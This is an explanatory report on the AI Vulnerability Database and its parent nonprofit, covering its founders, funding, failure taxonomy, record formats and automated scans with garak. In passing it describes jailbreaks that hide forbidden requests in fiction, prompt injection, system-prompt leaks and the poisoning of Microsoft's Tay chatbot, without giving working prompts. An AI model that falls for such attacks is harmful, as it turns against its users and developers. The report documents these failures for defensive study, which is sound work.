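# The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and the AI Vulnerability Database

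## Who founded the database, who runs it and who pays for it

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a free public collection of ways AI systems fail, with a scheme for classifying them. A small group of volunteers put the first version online in January 2023. AVID's parent body is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a US nonprofit that wants communities affected by AI to be able to recognize and deal with its flaws. At first AVID covered failures of any machine-learning model or dataset. Since a relaunch in 2026, which co-founder Subho Majumdar described in *What's New in AVID*, it has covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the applications and agents that developers build on them.

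### The idea from software security

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets an attacker do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files. Researchers find tens of thousands of these a year, and the industry tracks them through a public naming system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). After someone reports a flaw, usually to the software's maker, an authorized organization gives it a number and publishes a short description of the flaw and the product. The number lets people be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a famous flaw in a widely used logging library. The US National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, adds details such as a severity score to the CVE list. A company can check its own software against these entries to see what it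 needs to patch.

When AVID's founders started, AI had no real equivalent of the CVE system. CVE does handle ordinary bugs in AI software, such as a security hole in a chatbot's web server. It fits less well when a model sometimes treats one group of people worse than another, a problem that no patch will simply remove. One faulty model can also be used in dozens of products. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at a Carnegie Mellon institute, was still describing the gap in July 2026, in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. McIlvenny said that people who find an AI flaw often tell a single vendor, and that many flaws have probably gone unreported.

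The founders openly copied the model used in computer security. In the launch post, *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar compared the database's general entries to CVEs and its classification scheme to two catalogs of attackers' techniques from MITRE, the US nonprofit that started the CVE list. One of those catalogs, ATLAS, deals specifically with attacks on AI.

AVID defines "vulnerability" much more broadly than security engineers do. The definition in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit and also unintended failures, including demographic bias in a model or dataset, gaps in data, and a model whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. This is the main difference from ATLAS, which covers deliberate attacks. A related project, the AI Incident Database, collects cases where AI systems already in use went wrong. AVID's founders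 wanted to document failures in particular models or datasets, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. Their example is a set of bias measurements for bert-base-uncased, a small language model from Google that developers can download and build on. A developer could check these measurements before adopting the model.

The wide definition makes it harder to agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Two engineers who would usually agree on whether a login page lets a stranger in may disagree on whether a model is unfair. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in testing, where assessing a system for "fairness" without a precise and shared definition is likely to lead to debate about whether the result was really unfair. More than three years after the launch, Majumdar wrote in the relaunch post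 that the field still had no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. AVID would therefore stop adding vulnerability entries for the time being and file all new submissions as reports of single cases.

Some of those reports come from red-teaming, which is testing a system by trying to make it behave badly. The practice began in the military to find errors in plans, and computer security later adopted it. Friedler and colleagues describe the traditional version, in which a company's own security engineers look for ways to break a system and then for fixes. Red-teaming for generative AI is simpler. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, found that most exercises have four steps. Organizers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to bring out undesirable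 behavior, and analyze the results so that developers can reduce that behavior and test later models. The third step mostly involves typing prompts and adapting to the responses, or having software do so. People who had done red-teaming in other fields often told the researchers that this approach leaves out lessons from older practice, which also examined the organization around the system.

### From holiday project to nonprofit

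AVID grew out of discussions during 2022 about how to classify AI failures. Kotti Sasikanth, then finishing a master's degree at IIT Jodhpur in India, introduced it in an undated early post, *Hello World!*, as a place "by the community, for the community". According to AVID's review of its first year, a small group spent the 2022 holidays coding the website, compiling the first records and putting the taxonomy together from the earlier discussions. Version 0.1 went live in January 2023 with 18 records. ARVA, the database's parent organization, gained US recognition as a nonprofit only that April.

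The timing was lucky because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments and companies that had paid little attention to the risks of machine learning wanted to hear about them. The group spent 2023 mostly bringing people together. It ran a community workshop in February and another at the Mozilla Festival in March. In June it held two sessions at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, with partners that included UNICEF and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also sent comments to a US government inquiry on AI accountability. In July it released a first set of software tools, and in August it helped organize a large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. By December a second cohort of "builders" was working on the database and an editing interface for it.

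In February 2024 NIST (2024) named ARVA, a volunteer group, in the first cohort of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. ARVA hoped to help the agency develop ways of measuring AI safety. The long list of members included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but also banks, universities and a trade union federation's technology institute, so membership is better evidence of ARVA's willingness to take part than of its standing. In February 2025 ARVA and the research institute Data & Society published *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, ARVA's largest piece of research, after a year and a half of joint work. The relaunch came in 2026, with the narrower scope and new tools for importing records.

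### The people and their other jobs

In May 2026, AVID's *Community* page listed six people on its leadership team: Carol Anderson, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Nathan Butters, Jekaterina Novikova, Brian Pendleton and Subho Majumdar. The page gives no titles, so their formal roles are taken from older biographies. Butters and Pendleton are founding directors of ARVA. Blili-Hamelin, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Columbia, has been an officer of ARVA and the lead on AVID's taxonomy. According to Data & Society, he was co-leading the alliance by February 2025. Anderson and Novikova led AVID activities in 2023 with Will Pearce, who is not among the six. Majumdar co-founded AVID and wrote the posts for the 2023 launch and the 2026 relaunch.

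ARVA also has a board. At the start of 2024, AVID's leaders thanked two board members for their guidance: Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, and Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM. Chowdhury and Majumdar already knew each other's work well. The reading list for DEF CON's *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* includes both among the people behind Bias Buccaneers, a project on paying outsiders to find bias in algorithms. No board list for 2026 has turned up, so it is unclear whether either board member still serves.

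Several of these people have worked for companies that make, sell or audit AI. Majumdar was a scientist at Amazon's streaming service Twitch when AVID launched, and then co-founded Vijil, a startup that sells tools for testing and defending AI agents and has announced $23 million in total funding. Majumdar's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the Vijil job as ending in 2025 and the current post as assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. Butters was a senior product manager at Salesforce in early 2024, supporting the teams that build safeguards into its generative AI. Pendleton, an AI security researcher, has also led community work at AI Village, the DEF CON group that hosted the 2023 event. Until at least early 2025, Blili-Hamelin was a senior consultant at BABL AI, which audits algorithms for compliance with regulations.

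This is partly a strength, because people who build these systems for a living know how they break. It is also a conflict of interest, because Salesforce sells AI applications of a kind that AVID now catalogs, and a company like Vijil gains when customers worry about failing agents. There is no evidence that any employer has influenced an entry. AVID keeps its records in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can see what the editors add or change, which makes it harder to favor a company unnoticed. But the repository would not reveal a report that someone submitted through the web form and the editors never published.

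### The money

AVID's leaders described their first year as a grassroots effort with "no deep pockets backing us", and the known funding fits that description. Its first grant came in May 2023, when the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, a joint venture of Columbia's journalism school and Stanford's engineering school, awarded it one of twelve "Magic Grants" for 2023–24.

The institute's announcement gives no amounts, but Brown Institute's *Magic Grant Benefits and Expectations* lists a limit of $150,000 for 2021–22, or $300,000 for teams spanning both universities. Brown Institute's *Announcing the 2024-2025 "Magic Grant" Funding Opportunity* lists the same limits. The only person on AVID's team was Blili-Hamelin, a Columbia graduate, so a reasonable guess is that the project received at most $150,000, and it may have received much less.

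The grant was intended more to involve people in the database than to add data to it. Brown Institute's *AVID*, the project page, describes a plan to design a community-led editorial process and taxonomy, a governance structure that let outsiders take part, and a program of workshops and user studies. The short profile in Brown Institute's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin* says the grant work was about red-teaming and how it might help communities recognize and prevent harm from generative AI. The money also helped pay for ARVA members' time on an open letter about legal protection for researchers, as Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues acknowledged in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*. The subjects overlap, but the grant evidently paid for a fair amount of policy research along with the work on the database.

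The next funder was Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, which in June 2023 funded the Alliance's joint research on red-teaming with Data & Society. Singh and colleagues thank it for part of their funding, along with the Brown Institute and Siegel Family Endowment, a private foundation. They don't say how much money they received or how it was split between the Alliance and Data & Society.

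The remaining source is donations through Open Collective, a website where groups collect and spend money in public view. AVID's leaders promised to make every contribution public, though donors could remain anonymous. They also promised to spend the money on events, membership fees and support for researchers and engineers on particular projects.

Searches found neither an Open Collective ledger for ARVA nor a US tax filing, so yearly totals are unavailable. The tax filing may be missing because ARVA is small. ProPublica's free database of tax filings leaves out small organizations that file only an electronic postcard, according to the notes on its entry for a different nonprofit, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. US tax rules generally allow groups with annual receipts of $50,000 or less to file only the postcard. ARVA's income may well be under that limit, particularly if the Magic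 Grant went to Blili-Hamelin and never passed through ARVA's accounts, but outsiders can't confirm this without the filings.

### What this means for upkeep

All the known grants paid for projects with an end date. The Magic Grant covered one academic year, and the joint research finished in early 2025. But a database needs people to read and check submissions, merge duplicates and repair software for as long as it runs. AVID asks its own team to review each report that arrives through the web form, and the wider community consists of volunteers.

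The strain is visible on AVID's Hugging Face page, which has four small web applications. One was running, and another, a bias detector last updated in July 2023, displayed an error. The other two were asleep, but Hugging Face puts idle applications to sleep, and they can start again when someone visits.

The 2026 relaunch seems partly intended to address the shortage of people to do the work. Almost all of AVID's early contributors disliked filling in its long form, Majumdar wrote, so the new tools include an AI agent that drafts a report from a single web address. Other tools import records from outside databases. Majumdar also promised a new release every one to two weeks, a demanding schedule for volunteers that probably depends on this automation. The tools make records easier to add, but someone still has to check that they are correct.

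Being better known would not necessarily solve the problem. The AI Incident Database has been collecting cases for eight years, and central banks and intergovernmental organizations rely on it. Yet *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), the first in a series of posts about the database's need for money, describes years of work on a tight budget.

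## How a failure is classified and recorded

A volunteer who checks a submission must also decide what kind of failure it describes, using a taxonomy, or classification scheme, that AVID built. AVID hoped that engineers, product managers and policy staff would all use it to discuss what might go wrong with a system. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two views of the scheme. The effect view sorts failures by what goes wrong, and AVID designed it for auditors, who assess the risks of a system or its parts. The lifecycle view sorts failures by stage of development, for developers who want to keep risks in mind while they build, though one person may need both views.

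### The two views

The effect view has three domains, Security, Ethics and Performance, each divided into numbered categories and subcategories. In the code P0101 (data drift), the letter stands for the domain, the first two digits for the category (P0100, data issues) and the last two for the subcategory. The other categories on AVID's *Performance* page are model issues (P0200), privacy (P0300) and safety (P0400). Security includes over-permissive interfaces (S0300), ways of getting past a model (S0400), exfiltration, or the removal of secret material (S0500), and data poisoning (S0600). 0DIN, a program that pays researchers for flaws in generative AI, uses these Security codes to label its own list of attacks.

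Some of the main codes are:

| Code | Name | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| S0301 | Information leak | A chatbot reveals its hidden instructions |
| S0302 | Excessive queries | A flood of requests slows a service to a crawl |
| S0403 | Adversarial example | A slightly altered image fools a classifier |
| S0502 | Model theft | An attacker copies a model's internal parameters |
| S0601 | Ingest poisoning | A system learns from harmful material that users feed it |
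| E0101 | Group fairness | A model treats women worse than men |
| E0301 | Toxicity | A chatbot writes abusive messages |
| P0101 | Data drift | The inputs no longer resemble the training data |
| P0201 | Resilience/stability | A tiny change in the input changes the answer |
| P0402 | Physical safety | A robot injures someone |
| P0404 | Environmental safety | An AI system damages the environment |

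The Performance names are inconsistent. "Data drift" is a fault, but "encryption" (P0303) is a safeguard, so that code presumably marks a case where encryption failed or was missing. The domains also overlap. For example, a support chatbot that shows one customer another's billing history has both leaked information (S0301) and breached privacy (P0300). Editors can give a record several codes, but two editors could still easily classify the same failure differently.

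AVID took the stages of its lifecycle view from CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects that dates from the 1990s: business understanding (L01), data understanding (L02), data preparation (L03), model development (L04), evaluation (L05) and deployment (L06). These stages suit a team that starts with a business problem, collects data and trains its own model, but they fit less well now that many developers build on another company's model and never see its training data.

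AVID describes the two views as slices of a single space whose dimensions are domain, category and lifecycle stage. In practice, the effect code already contains the domain, so an editor needs only an effect code and a stage to classify a failure. An auditor interested in discrimination could look up everything under E0101, while a developer about to release a product could look up everything under L06.

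### The Tay chatbot as an example

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Unlike earlier chatbots, which mostly followed scripts, Tay learned from its conversations. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of a case study from MITRE's ATLAS catalog, describes a coordinated effort to get users to tweet abuse at Tay. The chatbot began to produce similar abuse, much of it racist or sexist, and Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. The AI Incident Database preserves a statement in which Microsoft said some replies were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it".

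AVID recorded the case as AVID-2022-V013, where V stands for vulnerability. AVID's *Schema* lists the case's four codes without explaining them, but the reasons for them are fairly easy to infer. S0601, ingest poisoning, covers the attack, in which users fed harmful material to a system that learned from it. E0301, toxicity, covers the abusive language the system produced. E0101, group fairness, fits because much of the abuse concerned women and minorities, although researchers often use the term for something narrower, such as a model that makes more errors for one group than another. L06, deployment, applies because the problem began after the system's release.

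An editor could reasonably have added P0401, psychological safety, which covers unwanted digital content. The stage is also debatable, because some critics said at the time that Microsoft should have expected and prevented the abuse, which would have meant decisions at L01 or L04. L06 is the stage where the failure appeared, but a developer who wants to avoid a similar failure needs to think about it much earlier.

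To let software read the codes, AVID writes them in a format from MISP, an open-source platform that security teams use to share information about threats. Dulaunoy and Iklody (2025), in *MISP taxonomy format*, describe a simple structure for "triple tags". Each tag has a namespace, which identifies the taxonomy, then a predicate for the broad category and a value for the specific one. Tay's three effect codes become:

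- `avid-effect:security:S0601`
- `avid-effect:ethics:E0101`
- `avid-effect:ethics:E0301`

The lifecycle view is in a separate file, so L06 gets its own tag from there. Because every tag starts with a namespace, one item can have tags from several taxonomies without confusion. For example, AVID's *garak* page shows an automated test for bullying with the tag `avid-effect:ethics:E0301` and, from a different taxonomy, `risk-cards:lmrc:bullying`. Anyone can write a taxonomy in the same format and propose it to AVID on GitHub.

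People can use the same format but different codes. 0DIN's list gives toxicity the code E0505 and scaling the code P0600, while AVID's codes are E0301 and P0203. A program that searched for AVID's toxicity code would miss 0DIN's entry. 0DIN may have worked from a different version of the taxonomy.

### Reports and vulnerability records

AVID keeps two kinds of record. A report covers one occurrence of a failure, with its evidence. A vulnerability record covers a failure that recurs, and editors can attach several reports to it. For example, AVID-2022-V001 covers gender bias in Google's bert-base-uncased. The model predicts missing words, so a tester can blank out a word in a sentence and see whether the model's prediction follows a stereotype.

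The record, AVID (2022), has two reports attached, each from a different test. AVID-2022-R0001 uses HONEST, which measures how often a model completes sentences about men or women with hurtful words. AVID-2022-R0003 uses WinoBias, a dataset of sentences about people in various occupations. AVID reports that the model's choices were significantly biased when it filled in the pronouns. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, because a quirk in one dataset is unlikely to explain both. AVID's documentation describes the same example with R0002 in place of R0003.

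This record has the codes E0101 and L05 (evaluation). As with Tay, the stage code marks when the failure was discovered. A language model learns its stereotypes largely from its training text, so a developer trying to prevent them would have to start at L02 or L03.

AVID's *Base Classes* divides reports into four types, in order of how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- An Issue is a qualitative finding from one example or a handful.
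- An Advisory is a qualitative finding from multiple incidents.
- A Measurement is a quantitative finding, with data and a metric.
- A Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

Both BERT reports are Detections. A higher type doesn't mean a more dangerous failure. The order suits bias better than security, because a claim of bias needs many examples, while one successful break-in proves that a security hole exists. The labels can also fit poorly. AVID's database classifies an entry about DB-GPT, an open-source AI application, as an Advisory, though the entry, copied from the CVE list, concerns a single software bug. The definition of a Detection sets no fixed threshold, so two testers with identical numbers could choose different types.

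Besides its codes and attached reports, a vulnerability record has these main fields:

- a short description, a longer explanation and references
- the affected "artifact", which may be a dataset, a model or a whole system
- the artifact's developer and deployer
- the class of record, such as an evaluation of a language model or a case from another database
- credits, dates of publication and last change, and a version number

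Reports have much the same fields. In the BERT record, the developer field is blank and the deployer is Hugging Face, which hosts the model, so those fields don't show that Google made it. The record also has no severity score and no field for a fix. OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, a catalog entry describing AVID's early aims, lists mitigation techniques among the things the database would store. A developer who reads the BERT record learns to be careful with the model but gets little help with what to do next.

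### Criticism of the categories

Pispa and Halunen criticized AVID's taxonomy in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, a paper at the 2024 European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security. They reviewed six existing frameworks and guides and found that only AVID was intended as a framework for AI vulnerabilities, but they thought it had serious gaps. Their main criticism is that it covers only model development and leaves out failures after deployment, such as those of a system whose sensor readings gradually get worse.

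This is mostly wrong. AVID already had a deployment stage and had used it, for instance in AVID (2023), a record of a Microsoft exercise where an automated system kept altering an image to make a product misclassify it. Worsening sensor readings would fit reasonably well under data drift. Pispa and Halunen have a better point about maintenance. They prefer a lifecycle from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, partly because it includes upkeep and retraining. AVID's last stage is deployment (L06), so a fault introduced by a later update has to be filed there with every other fault that arises in use.

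They also consider some of AVID's categories too broad, some too narrow and some not really vulnerabilities. They name one example of each but give reasons only for the last. Their broad example is environmental safety (P0404), which could include both the electricity a model uses and a farm robot that sprays too much pesticide. Those problems have almost nothing in common for anyone trying to fix them. Their narrow example is excessive queries (S0302), but that category is easier to defend because 0DIN uses it for attacks that overwhelm a service with requests, which is a distinct problem with its own remedies.

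They reject one category as a vulnerability, the lack of a global explanation (an account of how a model works overall). They agree that explanations help developers and users, but ask what the vulnerability would be. AVID has no good answer to this. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model works, so nearly every chatbot would have this vulnerability, and recording it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

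Pispa and Halunen, however, don't want to limit the list to attacks. They also count training data that accidentally leaves people out as a vulnerability. Their scheme has three steps. An analyst decides which phase the vulnerability affects (development, training or deployment), then which qualities it undermines, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy or safety. Finally, the analyst picks one of seven levels of impact, from a system that still works correctly to one that an attacker can direct beyond its normal limits.

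Under this scheme, Tay would probably be classified as a deployment problem that undermined fairness and safety, with attackers steering the system within its normal limits. This classification records how much control the attackers had, which AVID's four codes leave out. The scale is less useful for bert-base-uncased, where there was no attacker. Pispa and Halunen also warn that the level of impact is not a severity score. The scale ranks a failure that disables a car's collision avoidance below one that gives an attacker some control over its entertainment system, even though the first can be much worse.

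Some security teams count only attacks. Microsoft's guide to rating AI security flaws leaves out accidental failures, although the research behind it covers them. That makes sense for a team that has to decide which flaws to fix. AVID argues for counting unintended failures because product and policy teams also need its records. For them, a hiring model that wrongly rejects women is a problem whether or not an attacker caused the bias. The Tay case also supports the wider approach, since a list of attacks would include the poisoning but not the racist messages that made the case famous. The wide scope is defensible, but it doesn't justify every category, because a model that nobody can explain may still work perfectly well.

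### The 2026 changes

Until 2026 AVID mapped every record to its own taxonomy. The relaunch made that taxonomy one of several in a "Taxonomy Library". Users can now classify the same evidence by AVID's codes, by the attack techniques in ATLAS, by a company's own categories or by CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Majumdar argued that no single taxonomy covers everything that could go wrong with AI, and that different teams think in different terms. For example, a security team wants severity scores, while a policy team wants categories that match regulations.

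The choice of taxonomies answers part of the criticism. A security team with no use for environmental safety can ignore it, and CVSS can supply the severity rating that the BERT record lacks. But AVID still lists the same six lifecycle stages, none of which comes after deployment. A record that has only AVID codes also won't turn up in a search by ATLAS technique until a person or a program adds the right tag. CVSS has no obvious way to score a model that favors men, so the choice of taxonomies helps least with the unintended failures that set AVID apart.

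The pause on new vulnerability records addresses more directly the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability. A report is only a claim that a particular system failed in a particular way, so readers can accept it without agreeing that the failure is a vulnerability. AVID calls its current definition a working one and hopes to develop a standard with other organizations, but it has not said when it will resume adding vulnerability records.

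The drawback is that related reports are no longer grouped. The 2026 list has separate reports on jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) called "Story Teller", "Screenplay Deception" and "Show Character Role-Playing". Judging by the names, all three hide a forbidden request inside a piece of fiction. A vulnerability record could have linked them, as V001 links the two tests of BERT, and given developers one number for the underlying weakness. AVID arguably doesn't need to wait for an agreed definition of "vulnerability" to do this, because it already calls its database a collection of failure modes and could group reports under that name.

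## How automated scans fill the database, and what it holds

AVID opened in January 2023 with 13 vulnerability records and 5 reports, according to Majumdar's launch post. By 23 March 2026, it listed 40 vulnerability records and 740 reports. Nearly all the new reports date from 2026, and most came from software that tests models automatically, mainly a free program called garak.

Garak sends a language model many test prompts and scores its answers for failures. Leon Derczynski, a researcher in language processing, developed it, and the chip company NVIDIA now hosts the code. Garak has close ties to AVID. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists Majumdar as one of the garak paper's five authors, and Derczynski helped write the post announcing the link between the two projects.

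### From a scan to a record

Garak has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts meant to bring out one kind of failure. A detector then checks each response for that failure. For example, some probes test whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, and a detector can compare the model's suggestions with a list of real packages. Other probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions planted in the text a model receives), leaks of training data, abusive language and misinformation.

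A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak sends each prompt several times, five by default. It then shows the total number of responses and how many passed each detector. Garak marks a test as failed if even one response is bad, so the pass rate is more informative than the pass/fail label.

Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, demonstrate the process on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that anyone can download:

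1. The tester chooses a model and a set of probes. Garak sends the prompts and scores the responses.
2. Garak writes a log of the run, with details of the model, the prompts and the results.
3. The tester runs garak again on the log. It uses avidtools, AVID's software package, to convert the results into a file of AVID reports.
4. The tester submits the reports through AVID's web form, and AVID's team reviews them.

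According to the announcement, testers would soon be able to submit reports from the command line. In August 2026, NVIDIA's manual for garak still listed a module for AVID reports.

Besides converting garak logs, the package defines the fields of a record, lists the taxonomy's codes and imports data from other sources, according to AVID's *Python SDK*. A company could use it to keep a private database in the same format. The release history in piwheels' *avidtools* shows no releases between March 2024 and June 2025. AVID also has no reports numbered 2024, which is consistent with a volunteer project that was inactive for a while.

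Garak can also save editors from having to classify results, because a probe's author can attach AVID codes to it in advance. For instance, one probe in AVID's documentation checks whether a model will reproduce the signature of a harmless file used to test antivirus software. It has the codes for an information leak and an adversarial example. Every result from that probe should get the same codes, whoever runs it, which would avoid any disagreements between human editors.

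AVID (2026) left the domain and subcategory fields blank in some published reports, including AVID-2026-R0569, a test of a model from Liquid AI, and AVID-2026-R0672, a test of a model from Essential AI. Either the probes had no AVID codes or the conversion lost them. Both reports have the lifecycle code for evaluation (L05), but this shows only that the result came from testing. A developer who searched by type of failure would miss both reports.

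### How to read a garak report

The two reports also have very different results. The Liquid AI model passed all 32 attempts, so the database of failures also includes a test that found none. Such a report can help developers choose a model by showing what it handles well. But anyone who judges how unsafe a model is by counting its reports will wrongly treat this result as evidence that the model is unsafe.

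The Essential AI model passed one of ten attempts on a probe that tries to obtain illegal or contentious information. This looks much worse, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would run from almost zero to about 45%. The detector is called "MitigationBypass", which suggests that it checks whether the model's safeguards worked. A response could fail that check and still be wrong or useless to a criminal. The result justifies further testing, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the model could do.

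Even with a larger sample, detectors can disagree. AVID-2026-R0563 (AVID, 2026) records 256 attempts at an encoding test. One detector counted 236 passes and the other counted 243, so they disagreed on at least seven responses. The description also mentions two different encodings, a mistake that a careful reviewer would probably have corrected. The software apparently copied a general line that didn't fit this probe.

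AVID could use its Detection type to show readers which results are serious, but the only Detections are the five bias reports from 2022. All the garak results are Measurements.

### Other tools and imports

Giskard, an open-source tool for testing machine-learning models, works in much the same way. Dora and Majumdar's *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan* describes how a tester runs a scan and exports the results as AVID reports with one extra command. Giskard's detectors have AVID categories by default. The integration seems to have mattered less than garak's, though. No report title in the March 2026 list mentions Giskard, and by July 2026 Giskard listed the integration in its legacy documentation.

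A newer source is Inspect AI, a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute created for testing language models, according to its page, *Inspect*. AVID filed 23 reports of Inspect results dated May 2025, some of them covering tests of harmful behavior by agents and of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2026 AVID announced a connector that converts Inspect's logs into reports.

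Majumdar and Raj write in *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* that AVID also contributed two bias tests, BBQ and BOLD, to Inspect's public library. BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't contain enough information to answer it. It covers nine characteristics, including age, disability, religion and race. In BOLD, the model continues text about people from various groups, and other software scores the result.

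The scores are hard to interpret. AVID-2026-R0709 records a BOLD test of the Essential AI model (AVID, 2026). It has separate scores for toxicity, sentiment and "regard", meaning how favorably the text portrays a group. The average toxicity was 0.001, so abusive language was evidently rare. The regard score was 0.540 for gender but -0.076 for political ideology.

These numbers don't show whether the model is biased. Bias would appear as a difference between groups, such as men and women, but the table has a single figure for gender. The low political score is also hard to trust, because the regard classifier was trained on examples about gender and race. The report has no pass mark and no AVID category. The BERT reports from 2022 were more useful to a developer because they at least included the finding of bias from a statistical test.

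Other connectors copy records from existing databases. They let avidtools fetch an entry from the National Vulnerability Database by its CVE number, or an ATLAS case study by its case study number. Majumdar listed both connectors in the relaunch post, but AVID's documentation already described them in May 2024.

The new AI agent drafts a report from a web address by reading the page, extracting the relevant facts and filling in AVID's fields. This should help with write-ups on company blogs, which have no standard format for a simple converter to use. The agent could also introduce plausible mistakes, and Majumdar's announcement gives no figures for its accuracy.

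### What AVID listed in March 2026

The relaunch limited AVID to general-purpose AI, which includes models, applications, agents and developer tools. Majumdar justified the change by saying that many serious failures now happen in the system around a model. A narrower scope also makes sense for a small team, but it excludes new failures in models such as a bank's credit-scoring model, which can do a great deal of harm. Older records of that kind remain as legacy entries.

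Majumdar announced 277 new reports with the relaunch. By 23 March the database held 707 reports for 2026, numbered up to R0709 with two numbers missing. It also held 25 for 2025, none for 2024, three for 2023 and five for 2022. No later count or higher-numbered record has turned up, so it is unclear whether AVID has kept to its plan of a release every one to two weeks.

The titles and credits suggest these sources for the 707 reports:

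| Source | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Garak scans of six models | 511 | 72% |
| Entries with a CVE number in the title | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN | 66 | 9% |
| Product advisories, probably from the security company Mindgard | 26 | 4% |
| Inspect AI tests | 7 | 1% |
| Others | 4 | 1% |

Subtracting the seven Inspect tests and the 423 garak results dated March leaves exactly 277 reports, so everything AVID added between the announcement and 23 March probably came from automated tests.

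The total is a poor measure of the number of distinct flaws, because AVID files a separate report for each probe on each model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 88 consecutive reports, from R0284 to R0371. Four other models have 88 reports each, and one from Mistral has 71. If AVID grouped the results by probe, the 511 reports would become 88.

Even those 88 overlap, since fifteen are encoding tests and seven check for invented software packages in different programming languages. Most 0DIN reports, by contrast, cover several models each. One 0DIN report could therefore contain as much information as several garak reports, so comparing the totals would be misleading.

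Developers can download all six models in the garak scans, and none is a flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The scans are most useful to someone who wants to build on a smaller model and lacks the resources for much testing. Someone choosing among the leading commercial models would find less in the database, mainly individual jailbreaks and product flaws.

Some imported entries don't seem to belong in AVID. R0040 concerns Microsoft accounts, R0041 concerns a face-recognition service, and R0043 concerns Vision Builder AI, where "AI" stands for "Automated Inspection". R0241 and R0243 have identical titles but different CVE numbers, which may be an error in the source or in the import. These are a few entries out of hundreds, but a human reviewer should catch entries like these.

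The product advisories are more reassuring. One is for a flaw in a prompt-injection filter from Vijil, despite Majumdar's link to that company.

### How AVID compares with three other databases

In AVID's *Introduction*, the group describes its database as a bridge between the National Vulnerability Database, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The main differences are:

| Database | What it records | Who can submit | Who checks | Is the maker told? | Size |
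|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Security flaws in particular products | Anyone, through an authorized organization | That organization, sometimes the maker itself | Usually, before publication | 330,239 entries |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI, with case studies | Anyone can propose a case | MITRE | No standard step | 84 techniques |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm from AI in use | Anyone | Its editors | No standard step | More than 1,000 incidents |
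| AVID | Failures of general-purpose AI | Anyone | AVID's team | No step in its published workflow | 740 reports and 40 vulnerability records |

The CVE total runs through 2025 and comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, an analysis by the security vendor TrendAI. The ATLAS figure is for February 2026 and is less certain because it comes from a news digest, Last Week in AI (2026). The counts aren't directly comparable, since an ATLAS technique can cover thousands of attacks while a garak report covers one test of one model.

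About one in six AVID records seems to come from CVE, ATLAS or the AI Incident Database. Ninety-three reports have CVE numbers, and 34 of the 40 older vulnerability records have titles that match cases in ATLAS or the AI Incident Database. Those 34 include attacks on malware detectors, a security robot that ended up in a fountain, and the Tay chatbot. The other six cover bias in three small language models and failures of ChatGPT.

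AVID includes only a small share of AI-related CVEs. TrendAI counted 2,130 for 2025, while AVID has 26 with 2025 CVE numbers. A security team deciding what to patch would do better to search the National Vulnerability Database.

The CVE list gained 48,164 entries in 2025, and TrendAI found that the number of AI-related entries grew about twice as fast as the total. NIST had already built up a large backlog of unprocessed entries in 2024. AVID can't reduce NIST's workload by copying entries that NIST must still process. It could help more by giving failures such as bias a place outside the CVE system.

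AVID's distinctive contribution is a public set of test results tied to named models. CVE has no natural place for a finding such as a model passing one jailbreak test in ten, and the AI Incident Database normally lists a system only after it has caused or nearly caused harm. AVID can publish such a finding before anyone builds a product on the model. Anyone with garak can produce similar results, so the benefit is mostly convenience and a permanent record that others can cite. That is useful, but it would be more useful if AVID added the missing categories and clearly marked which results are bad.

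### Who uses it

Some outside organizations have adopted AVID's data or format. In May 2026, VulnCheck, a company that supplies data on software flaws, included AVID in its list of sources, *Vulnerability Databases*. modsys, a third-party testing tool, can write AVID reports. Garak's AVID codes may reach the most people, because NVIDIA sells AI software to businesses and, according to NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins*, its NeMo Auditor runs on garak. But a company can run the auditor without opening AVID or noticing its codes.

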